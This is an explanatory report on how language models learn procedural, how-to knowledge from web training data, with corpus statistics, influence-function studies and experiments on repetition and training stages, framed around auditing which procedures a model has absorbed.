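# Procedural knowledge that language models absorb from web data, and how to audit it

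## What procedural knowledge is and how it enters a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from large collections of text, much of it from the web. A good deal of that text explains how to do things, such as cook a stew, service a turnstile, sell a flat or run a laboratory method. Models absorb part of this knowledge, and users ask them for it. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project that collects instructions from web pages and tests models on them, cites a count by Chatterji and colleagues in which how-to advice made up about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. Most instructions are harmless, but some would help a person do serious damage, and anyone responsible for a model has reason to find out which of the dangerous ones it has learned.

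### Fact, procedure, operational detail

How2Everything includes web instructions for glazing nuts in a Crock Pot, an electric slow cooker. The cook preheats the pot on high for 15 to 20 minutes, adds the nuts, stirs in melted butter and then powdered sugar, and cooks the mixture, covered, on high for 15 minutes. The cook then removes the lid, turns the heat down to low, and cooks the nuts for two to three hours, stirring occasionally, until the glaze is crisp. Finally, the cook adds spices and cools the nuts on racks or waxed paper.

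A procedure is a sequence of actions, usually ordered, that leads to a stated goal. A recipe for glazed nuts is a procedure. A person can know that a slow cooker has a high and a low setting, and many other facts about butter and sugar, without knowing how to glaze a nut. Chang and colleagues use the phrase "goal-conditioned sequence of actions", which makes the role of the goal explicit. The goal determines which actions belong and which differences matter. For example, someone making a terracotta pot as a gift can change the gift message given in the original instructions and still meet the goal.

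Chang and colleagues also gave a language model the goal, the ingredients and equipment, and the number of steps, and had it write the recipe. In the model's version, the cook puts the nuts in the pot, adds butter, sugar and spices, cooks everything on low with some stirring until the glaze thickens, and moves the nuts to racks. It reads like a recipe but omits the original's cooking times, the period on high and any mention of the lid. These are operational details, meaning the quantities, settings, timings, order and troubleshooting advice that anyone needs to carry out a procedure.

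Order belongs on that list because some steps only work after others. In another of the project's examples, the seller of a share in a jointly owned flat must notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days in case they want to buy it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, wrote fluent steps for the sale but left out the wait. Two other models rearranged and reworded the steps but kept the wait, and their versions passed.

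How much detail is enough is less clear than the example of the nuts suggests. For a routine laboratory method of copying DNA, Gemini's answer called for a program "optimized" for the purpose, and the answer from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus called for "appropriate cycling conditions". Neither gave the temperatures or times. The automated judge that Chang and colleagues use for scoring failed Gemini's answer and passed Claude's, and it is hard to see why. Whether a text contains enough operational detail depends partly on the reader, since a technician who runs the method every week could fill in the missing settings and a first-year student could not.

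### Knowing how and describing how

These terms draw on a distinction Ryle (1945) made in *Knowing How and Knowing That* between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that no amount of knowing-that adds up to knowing-how. In his example, a clever chess player tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would not solve this, because he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

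People could cook before anyone wrote cookery books. The books extract rules from what good cooks already do, and they help people who are still learning. Ryle says that a chef's excellence lies in his cooking, not in his citing Mrs Beeton, the Victorian cookery writer.

Philosophers still argue about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a rival view, intellectualism, on which knowing how is a kind of knowing-that. So knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. An obvious objection is that a learner can know this and still be unable to swim, for example if her instructor points at a swimmer and tells her that she could swim that way too. Many intellectualists reply that she grasps the proposition through observation, not in the practical way that knowing how requires. Critics find this "practical" grasp obscure.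 Pavese, an intellectualist, models it on a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that the system can already perform. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the learner cannot swim.

A model that writes out the nut recipe correctly is in a similar position to hers. It has a description of what a cook knows how to do, which came from people who could do it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot actually file taxes or replace a kitchen faucet, though it can represent the steps. Ryle, however, treats giving good advice as a separate skill that requires an ability to abstract, to express and to impress. Someone may have that skill without being able to do what they advise. If a model has any know-how about cooking, it is of this advisory sort. Its advice still matters to an auditor, because the person reading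 it can carry it out.

Research on language models adopted Ryle's distinction and changed it. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite him for "declarative" knowledge (knowing that) and "procedural" knowledge (knowing how), such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. For their experiments, they narrow procedural knowledge to a general strategy for solving a problem, with every specific fact removed. This definition suits arithmetic puzzles but works poorly for recipes, because "two to three hours on low" would presumably count as a fact, and the procedure without it would be too vague to cook from. A broader definition is more useful for an audit: procedural knowledge is what a model has learned that lets it state or apply procedures, as opposed to stating facts.

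### Procedures that run, and skills that stay off the page

The word "apply" matters because some procedures consist only of text and symbols. A model that writes a working program has produced something a computer can run immediately, and a model that works through a long division line by line has done the division. Chang and colleagues call these procedures executable, meaning that running them shows whether they are correct. They include computer code, commands, calculations and the reasoning strategies a model follows while it solves a problem. A recipe or a legal process is descriptive, since the model can only write it down and someone else has to carry it out.

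The difference affects how a model's work can be checked. A tester can run a program to see whether it fails, but carrying out thousands of generated procedures, such as instructions for glazing nuts, is impractical. Chang and colleagues instead have a second language model compare the generated steps with those on the original web page and judge whether any generated step would prevent someone from reaching the goal. They excluded pure calculations, because those can be checked against the correct answer. They also excluded tasks that depend on the buttons and menus of a particular piece of software.

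Even a complete and correct description can leave a reader unable to do the task. Another example in the same collection describes how to make a glass piece with a netted pattern in six short steps. The maker rolls glass canes into a cup and twists it, makes a second cup with the opposite twist, and blows the second cup inside the first. A reader who has never worked with hot glass will fail at this, even if the instructions include a furnace temperature. The reader lacks tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that written instructions leave out. Ryle held that experts in a discipline "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it in the way they work.

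Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with operational detail because bad instructions lack both. Operational detail can be written down, so when it is missing, either the author chose to omit it or a model made a mistake. Most tacit knowledge can't be written down, although some becomes operational detail when a practitioner records a trick that colleagues used to learn by watching. Even the nut recipe relies on a little tacit knowledge, since the cook has to judge when the glaze has turned crisp. Researchers disagree about how much such gaps hinder someone who wants to misuse written instructions.

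### From web page to model

Web pages enter a model's training data through a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Developers then remove menus, duplicates and junk, and often add books, code and scientific papers. They train the model on the resulting text, called a corpus.

Software then cuts the corpus into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. During training, the model receives a stretch of text, say "cover and cook on high for 15", and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable next time. The model learns about procedures in this phase only because that knowledge helps it predict text. Nobody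 labels the passage as a recipe or tells the model that cooking times matter.

Perplexity measures how good the predictions are. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where the term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty.

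A model's perplexity on a document falls quickly as the document is repeated in training. Chang and colleagues continued training Olmo 3 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and controlled how often certain web documents appeared. The model's perplexity was 10.4 on documents absent from this run, 6.1 on documents that appeared three times, and 1.4 on documents that appeared ten times. A perplexity of 1.4 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 70%, which is close to having memorized the page.

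Developers train models in stages, and procedures can enter at any of them. Pretraining is by far the longest. The seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, went through about 3.9 trillion tokens in pretraining. Midtraining continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the higher-scoring ones. They also train it to decline some requests. OpenAI's GPT 5 refused to write steps for the DNA-copying method and offered an outline instead, so its response doesn't show whether it could have written the steps.

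The share of procedures that a model writes without a fatal flaw rises unevenly across these stages. For OLMo 2 7B, it was 10.4% at the end of pretraining, 22.3% after midtraining and 27.4% after post-training. For the one-billion-parameter version, it rose from 1.6% to 6.4% with midtraining, then fell to 6.0% after post-training. Perplexity did not reflect all of this improvement. In the 32-billion-parameter version, midtraining doubled the success rate from 17.7% to 35.5%, while perplexity on the original web steps barely changed (6.12 before, 6.18 after). It is unclear from the scores alone whether midtraining added new procedures or made the model better at writing out what it had already absorbed.

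There is better evidence for post-training, and it suggests that post-training draws out what a model learned earlier. Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training method to copies of Olmo 3 7B taken from different points in its pretraining. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 percentage points to the success rate of a copy that had completed a tenth of pretraining, and 20.3 points to that of the fully pretrained model. In a separate run, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on science and technology procedures alone, and its score on food and dining rose by 7.5 points. The model cannot have learned recipes from those examples. More likely, it learned to write steps with fewer gaps and applied that skill to cooking knowledge it already had.

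### Three kinds of audit

An auditor can look for a procedure in three ways. A corpus audit searches the training text for a given kind of content, to find out whether the model had such material to learn from. Tracing links something the model wrote to training documents that match it or influenced it, to find out where the output came from. A model audit tests which procedures the trained model can produce. For the glazed nuts, the auditor would search the corpus for slow-cooker recipes, look for the source pages of a recipe the model had written, or ask the model for a recipe and check its instructions for the lid and the timings.

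A model that can predict a document's text may still fail to write a sound procedure. In the repetition experiment, Olmo 3 7B could predict documents almost word for word after they had appeared ten times in the run, but it wrote a sound procedure only 16.5% of the time, compared with 14.0% when the source document was absent. The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 37.9% of the time after ten appearances and 33.3% of the time when the document was absent.

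## How much of the web is instructions

Before searching a corpus for procedures, an auditor needs a rough idea of how many it holds. The answer depends on what the auditor counts. Counting every page that contains some steps gives a larger number than counting only the pages that exist to teach a task. Counting the procedures themselves requires extracting them first.

### Counting tutorial pages

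*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as Health and Food & Dining, and 24 formats, such as News Article and Product Page. The Tutorial format (in full, "Tutorial & How-to Guide") covers cooking recipes, do-it-yourself instructions, WikiHow pages and Khan Academy courses. The page must contain the actual instructions, so a link to a recipe is not enough. Each page gets exactly one format, and a page that mixes several is labeled with the most prominent one.

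Labelling billions of pages with a large model would cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-405B to label a sample of pages and trained a far smaller model to reproduce its labels. They ran the smaller model over 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after removing junk and duplicates. Tutorials made up 3.6% of this corpus, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs and 11.5% for product pages.

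The small model gave the same format label as the large one, Llama, on 91.8% of the test pages where Llama was at least 75% confident. This leaves out about a fifth of the test pages, presumably the hardest. The figure also measures only agreement with Llama, which can be wrong. Even a low error rate matters for a rare format. If the small model mistook 1% of all other text for tutorials, more than a quarter of what it labelled Tutorial would be something else.

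The tutorial category is also narrow. A company's troubleshooting guide for its own product goes under Customer Support, a programmer's manual under Documentation, and an answer on a site like Stack Exchange under Q&A Forum. Adding those three formats and FAQ pages to tutorials brings the total to 6.2%. That is still a crude estimate, because it includes support pages without steps and leaves out the many blog posts that have them.

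### How data selection changes the share

Developers rarely train on everything that survives basic cleaning. Many use a quality filter, a model that scores each page, to keep only the best pages. Wettig and colleagues tested two of these filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of text in each format before and after filtering.

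| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Customer Support | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Documentation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| FAQ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |

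Both filters raise the share of tutorials, and with either one the first five formats together come to roughly 10.5%. But the amount of tutorial text falls, because the filters discard most of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, which implies that FineWeb-Edu cuts tutorial text from around 7 billion tokens to 2 billion. It keeps more than a quarter of the tutorial text but only 15% of the text overall.

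FineWeb-Edu's filtering also changes the mix of subjects. Science and technology grows from 4.1% of the corpus to 15.8%, while food and dining shrinks from 3.6% to 1.4%. The tutorials that remain are therefore probably more technical than those on the web at large. An auditor who samples the open web to estimate what is in a model's training data could underestimate how much of it is technical.

Developers can also choose the mixture themselves. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different blends of formats to predict which blend would do best on two standard tests. The predicted best blend contained 20.2% tutorials for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and 5.3% for MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. A compromise blend for both tests contained 20.3%, more than five times the natural share. A larger model trained on that compromise scored 60.9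 on HellaSwag, up from 57.5, and 31.7 on MMLU, up from 30.3. They warn that such predictions are noisy and may not hold for bigger models. Still, developers have an ordinary commercial reason to train a model on far more instructions than a random sample of the web would contain.

### Counting by the kind of knowledge

The format of a page is only a rough guide to what it teaches. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, labels every document in twelve categories. One category sorts documents by the kind of knowledge the author uses, following Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify learning goals. Factual knowledge covers the basic elements of a subject, conceptual knowledge the relations between them, procedural knowledge the methods of the discipline, and metacognitive knowledge awareness of how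 one learns.

The labelling resembles WebOrganizer's. Hojel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, label about 100 million documents. They gave it no definitions of the four kinds of knowledge and relied on what it had already learned about Bloom's taxonomy. They then trained a model one sixty-fourth the size to reproduce the labels, and this smaller model labelled the whole dataset in about a week on 512 processors.

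To test reliability, they compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of documents on which two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the knowledge category, the small model scored 0.63 on 2,017 random documents and 0.65 on 871 science and technology documents. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.63 would mean agreement on about 82% of documents.

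That score is usable but weak. On the random documents, only two of the twelve categories scored lower, and both concern damage to the text during collection. Page format, for which Hojel and colleagues copied WebOrganizer's 24 labels, scored 0.88. The scoring was also lenient, because an annotator could give a document two labels and a single match counted as agreement. The choice of labelling model made a large difference. Qwen2.5-72B, a bigger model from the same family as the teacher, scored 0.46 on the random documents, against the teacher's 0.62.

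Another problem is that the reference labels came from language models. Hojel and colleagues defend this choice with a trial in which six people labelled 1,150 documents, and each person agreed more with the models than with the other people. But the trial covered subject, format, reasoning depth and education level, not the knowledge category, so it offers no evidence that people would call the same documents procedural as the models did.

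The labels are public, so a short database query can count the documents marked procedural. The result would carry all of this uncertainty, and there is no reason to expect it to match the 3.6% for tutorials. WebOrganizer classifies a research paper describing a laboratory method as Academic Writing, but the paper's main knowledge label could well be procedural. A Khan Academy lesson on why the seasons change counts as a tutorial, although it explains a concept and gives the reader nothing to do. Bloom's procedural label can also cover too much, since an author can use a discipline's methods without setting out a procedure. WebOrganizer's percentages also measure text, while the query would count documents.

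Essential-Web has both sets of labels, so an auditor could compare them on the same pages. Pages labelled procedural but not Tutorial would be a good place to look for instructions that a search of how-to pages misses.

### From pages to procedures

Unlike page labels, How2Mine, the part of How2Everything that collects procedures, separates the steps of a recipe from the personal story that precedes many recipes online. Chang and colleagues began with 980,000 pages from DCLM, a large public corpus of web text. They took only pages that WebOrganizer labels as tutorials and drew them evenly from 14 topics.

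GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked each page for a well-formed sequence of steps and, if it found one, extracted the goal and the steps in order. A simple program then discarded procedures with fewer than five steps as trivial, those with more than fifteen as too complex, and those whose steps had very similar wording. The nut recipe, which has eight steps, passes these filters.

GPT-4.1 next removed procedures that are hard to evaluate fairly. It dropped pure calculations, software menus, open-ended creative tasks such as writing a story, and procedures that depend on a specific named person, product or place. It also dropped lists whose items could go in any order, and anything unreasonable or nonsensical.

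For each remaining procedure, the model rewrote the goal to make it more specific and listed the tools and materials that the steps mention. A specific goal such as "make spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze in a Crock Pot" has fewer right answers than "make glazed nuts". Finally, the model checked the entries and removed those that still made no sense.

Chang and colleagues collected 351,162 procedures from 189,000 web domains for $5,717 in model fees, or about 1.6 cents each. They set aside 7,000 as How2Bench, a test of how well models write procedures. They used GPT-4.1 to check whether those 7,000 would reasonably achieve their goals, and 96.6% passed. GPT-4.1 had also extracted and filtered the procedures, so a check by people or by a different model would be more convincing.

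The pipeline was designed to produce good test questions, and it yielded 351,162 procedures from 980,000 pages, or 36%. This is not the share of the web that is procedural. Every page in the sample had already been labeled a tutorial, and tutorials are a small part of the web, so the figure is too high in that respect. Sampling evenly across topics also gave rare subjects the same weight as common ones. The filters lowered the figure by removing many real procedures, such as recipes with only four steps and repairs with as many as twenty.

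Those exclusions would be a poor fit for an audit, because the procedures an auditor would most want to see include long and complex ones and some that depend on a named product. Anyone adapting How2Mine to inventory a corpus would have to loosen the filters and accept a messier collection.

Cost is another limit. If 3.6% of Essential-Web's documents were tutorials, it would contain about 850 million of them. At How2Mine's price per page, processing them all would cost roughly $5 million. The estimate is loose because it applies a share of text from one corpus to documents in another, but it suggests that most outside auditors could not afford the work, though a large developer could.

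### Steps in other places

Many instructions appear on pages that aren't tutorials. Someone explains how to free a stuck valve in a forum reply, a scientist describes a method in a paper, or a cook talks through a dish in a transcribed video. WebOrganizer files these pages under Comment Section, Academic Writing and Audio Transcript, which together make up 13.5% of its corpus. It is unknown how much of that text consists of steps. At least some of that text does, since Chang and colleagues report that their pipeline can also extract valid procedures from academic writing and encyclopedia-style articles.

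Bloom's label does not depend on format, so it could identify some of these pages, but it also describes a whole document. Essential-Web allows a second label when a document fits two. Even so, if only one reply in a long thread gives useful instructions, that reply would probably not determine either label. To find such passages, an auditor has to examine text in pieces smaller than a page.

Code adds to the undercount, because model developers often take it from software repositories instead of the general web. Hojel and colleagues trained one of their test models on half web text and half Python code, so a survey of web pages would describe only half of that model's training data.

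Neither project counts instructions in languages other than English. When Hojel and colleagues built Essential-Web, their language filter removed about 36 billion documents, 50.8% of those left after deduplication. Instructions in Hindi or Swahili may be rarer or more common than in English, and they may cover different tasks. An auditor of a multilingual model would find the English figures a poor substitute for a separate count.

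### How often people ask

The main figure for demand is the 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations classed as how-to, mentioned earlier. Chang and colleagues report similar trends in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, so the result is less likely to be specific to ChatGPT.

The 8.5% figure covers one category of request. Someone who asks for a working program or a worked calculation also wants a procedure in the broad sense, but a classifier might well put that conversation in another category. Comparing 8.5% of conversations with 3.6% of text also doesn't show that people want instructions more than twice as often as the web provides them, because a conversation can be one line or a hundred, and a single good recipe page can answer thousands of people.

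## How a model learns a procedure from text

A model trained on a page about glazing nuts might later write the recipe by reproducing steps it stored from that page. It might instead work out the steps from how such recipes usually go, which it learned from thousands of pages. It could also do some of both, such as storing the cooking times and working out the rest. The difference matters to an auditor because only stored text has a single source that someone can find and remove.

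### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to find out whether a model learned something from a document is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two versions. Doing this for every document would take too much compute. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Suppose a developer gives one document $x$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

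$$J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(x,\theta)$$

Here $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on the document, a number that is low when the model predicts the text well, and $J(\theta)$ is the average loss over all the training data. At the minimum, the slope of this sum is zero in every direction. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the parameters shift as the document gains weight. Multiplying the shift by its effect on some quantity $f$ gives the document's influence on $f$:

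$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

The last term, $\nabla L(x,\theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on the document. It has one number per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks parameter changes in directions where that average loss rises sharply. The first term, $\nabla f(\theta)$, shows how each parameter affects the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer that the model has written.

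Suppose a model has a single parameter, the gradient of the document's loss is −3, the gradient of the answer's log-probability is 2, and the Hessian is 6. The influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1, which means the log-probability rises by 1 and the answer becomes about 2.7 times as probable. If the Hessian were 60, because the rest of the data constrained the parameter more tightly, the influence would be only 0.1.

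For a model with seven billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues had adapted to large language models a year earlier. It treats the model's layers as independent of one another and covers only the feed-forward layers, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Even this reduced version required about 70 billion numbers. Ruis and colleagues estimated these from 100,000 documents. They also compressed the gradient for each answer, because a full one takes about as much memory as the model.

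With so many shortcuts, the influence scores could be meaningless, so Ruis and colleagues checked them by retraining. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic. When they removed 2,000 examples at random and retrained, the model answered 57% of the test questions correctly. When they instead removed the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores, it answered 38% correctly. Removing examples chosen by a simpler method that ignores the Hessian lowered accuracy to 43%. The results on a second reading test were similar but less clear. These checks cover fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Ruis and colleagues did not attempt the same check on pretraining data, which would take far more compute.

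### Pages that help with every slope

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models trained on the same data, Command R 7B and 35B. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions involved finding the slope of the line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The researchers chose problem types that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and had the models write out their steps. They then scored how much each of 5 million documents influenced each answer. These documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, were sampled from the whole course of pretraining.

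A document that teaches how to calculate a slope should help with every slope question, whatever the numbers. To test this, researchers correlated the 5 million document scores for one question with those for another, across many pairs of questions. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. The researchers also wrote control questions that look like reasoning problems but contain the answer, such as one that gives the slope of a line and then asks for it. The scores for that question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions.

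The result was weaker for other kinds of problem. For each kind, Ruis and colleagues found the highest correlation between any of its questions and a question that involved no reasoning, then counted how many pairs within the kind exceeded it. Of 190 possible pairs, 138 exceeded it for slopes with the 35B model, 120 for slopes with the 7B model, and 84 for two-step sums. Only 34 did for linear equations, and they concede that superficial similarities mainly explain those correlations. Layout also affected the slope results. Two answers that were identical except for the numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two that reached the same slope but used different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55.

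They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For the reasoning questions, the rates were 7.4% with the 7B model and zero with the 35B model. The 7.4% represents two answers, each pieced together from separate documents. Two out of 40 questions would be 5%, and it is unclear how they arrived at 7.4%.

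An answer can rank highly only if it is in the sample. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained the result of a needed step but did not rank in the top 500. So the 7B model had seen those results, but other documents influenced it more. For the slopes and linear equations, they found such documents for only three steps. The absence of answers from the top 500 is therefore good evidence that other documents had more influence on the sums, but poor evidence of this for the slopes and linear equations.

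For slopes, the documents that did rank highly are better evidence. Pages that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. For the sums, one practice sheet on the order of operations reached the top ten for 11 of the 20 questions. It included 5 − 3, which one question required, but it is unlikely to have contained the sums for all 11.

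For the 7B model, Stack Exchange pages were about 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. For the 35B model, they were 62 times as common. Code was also overrepresented. But the same sources were also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, and among the top documents for the control questions. Code evidently strongly affects this kind of answer, but it does not always help.

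Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. This would be expected if a model assembles a method from many pages. For the 35B model, however, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues warn that this may be noise, since in the most extreme case the top document was unrelated to the question.

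### Could the sample have missed the important pages?

Ruis and colleagues raise the possibility that the models depend on documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens contains none of them. This would reverse their conclusion, because the study would have ranked documents that hardly matter, and documents containing the answers might rank highly in the full corpus. If the models trained on a few trillion tokens, as is common, the sample is about a tenth of one percent of the data.

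They think this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, and the correlations were strong and mostly absent for the control questions. They also doubt that a model would depend on rare pages to subtract and multiply small numbers. The argument for slopes is simpler, because two points with coordinates below 100 can be chosen in about 100 million ways, and the web does not contain a worked answer for each. A model that usually gets such questions right must be calculating at least part of the answer, although it could still recall the result of a single subtraction.

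A harder problem is that Cohere had fine-tuned the models that wrote the answers, while the influence scores cover only pretraining data. The step-by-step layout, and perhaps some of the method, could have come from the fine-tuning examples. Ruis and colleagues rely on earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has.

Documents' influence scores were also nearly uncorrelated between the two models, with an average correlation of 0.03 on the same slope questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model draws on very different data. Another explanation is that the approximations introduce errors specific to each model. In either case, a list of influential documents for one model is a poor guide to those for another.

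### Teaching a model one new procedure

Influence scores are estimates made after training. A controlled experiment can instead add a procedure to the training data and test whether the model learns it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora, Ruis and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of new Python functions, then asked for a function's output on a given input without showing the code again.

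Models that had learned to predict a function's code could not run it unless they were also trained on both code and worked examples for a separate set of functions. In one version of the experiment, the models were trained on this set first, then on the code of the remaining functions. In the other, they were trained on all the code first, then on the worked examples. Both orders worked better than mixing everything together. Apparently the models learned from the worked examples how code relates to results, and applied this to functions for which they had been given only the code.

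After such training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B learned an algorithm from a single piece of code about as well as from 100 worked examples. It still carried out the algorithm less reliably than when the code was in the prompt, and the models learned algorithms better from code than from English descriptions. So a model can learn from instructions to carry out a procedure it has never seen performed, but imperfectly, and only if it has learned from other data how instructions of that kind work.

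Recipes are easier in one respect, because a user who asks for a recipe wants text much like the text on the page, and the model can state the procedure without converting it to another form. The difficulty that Cook and colleagues studied matters more when a model has to apply a procedure, for example by adapting a recipe to a different pot.

More recent work on code suggests that models can store a method separately from its wording. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to change what it writes. The researchers found one vector for a particular function without asking for any code in the programming language Haskell, and another for Haskell without asking for the function. When they added both vectors, the model wrote the function in Haskell. Models that they fine-tuned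 on invented algorithms in Python could also use those algorithms in other languages, which would be hard if the models had stored only the Python text.

### Showing a page ten times

The repetition experiment by Chang and colleagues, described earlier, came closest to testing ordinary instructions. They gave Olmo 3 7B and 32B another 10 billion tokens of midtraining, in which each chosen page appeared 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times. They then extracted 13,500 procedures from those pages, 2,700 for each level of exposure, and asked the models to write steps for the same goals. The table shows the models' perplexity on the pages and the percentage of generated procedures that the automated judge passed.

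| Times the page appeared | 7B perplexity | 7B sound procedures (%) | 32B perplexity | 32B sound procedures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 39.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 1.4 | 38.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 37.9 |

Perplexity falls with every repetition, but nearly all of the improvement in the procedures comes with the first appearance. With 2,700 procedures in each group, chance alone would move these percentages by about one point either way. The gains from the first appearance, 3.3 and 6.0 points, are larger than that, while the differences between one appearance and ten are small enough to be mostly chance. However, the groups appear to consist of different pages, so some of the gain from the first appearance could come from easier goals.

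Storing the page therefore did little to help the models write the procedure. They may have learned most of what they needed elsewhere, or the prompts may have failed to elicit the stored text. A model may recite a page word for word when given its opening words, but these prompts gave only a reworded goal and a list of materials. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The top row of the table also does not show how the models do on procedures that are new to them. The pages in that group were absent from midtraining, but Olmo 3's earlier pretraining data probably included other instructions for many of the same tasks.

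### Form before substance

Chang and colleagues also tested models at points throughout pretraining. They describe the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as reaching "non-trivial performance" about 5% of the way through. That is generous, because its score was then 0.56%, or about 39 sound procedures out of 7,000. The trend is clearer in larger models, so the table shows Olmo 3 32B's score over pretraining, alongside two simple measures of form.

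| Share of pretraining completed | Sound procedures (%) | Wrong number of steps (%) | Same step written twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 17.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 32.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

After a tenth of pretraining, Olmo 3 32B almost always wrote the requested number of steps and rarely repeated one, but only 17% of its procedures would have worked. That share nearly doubled over the rest of pretraining. Another evaluation in the same project gives a higher score 5% of the way through pretraining, 17.2%, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

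It makes sense that models learn the format first. Every how-to page shows what a list of steps looks like, so a model sees many examples, while far fewer pages explain a detail such as how long to leave the lid on a pot of nuts. The pattern does not show whether the later gains came from learning such details or from understanding better how steps depend on one another.

### Another meaning of "procedural data"

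Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, use "procedural data" to mean the output of simple algorithms, such as strings of balanced brackets, sorted lists of numbers, or patterns that evolve by a fixed rule, rather than text that explains how to do something. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) uses the term in the same sense.

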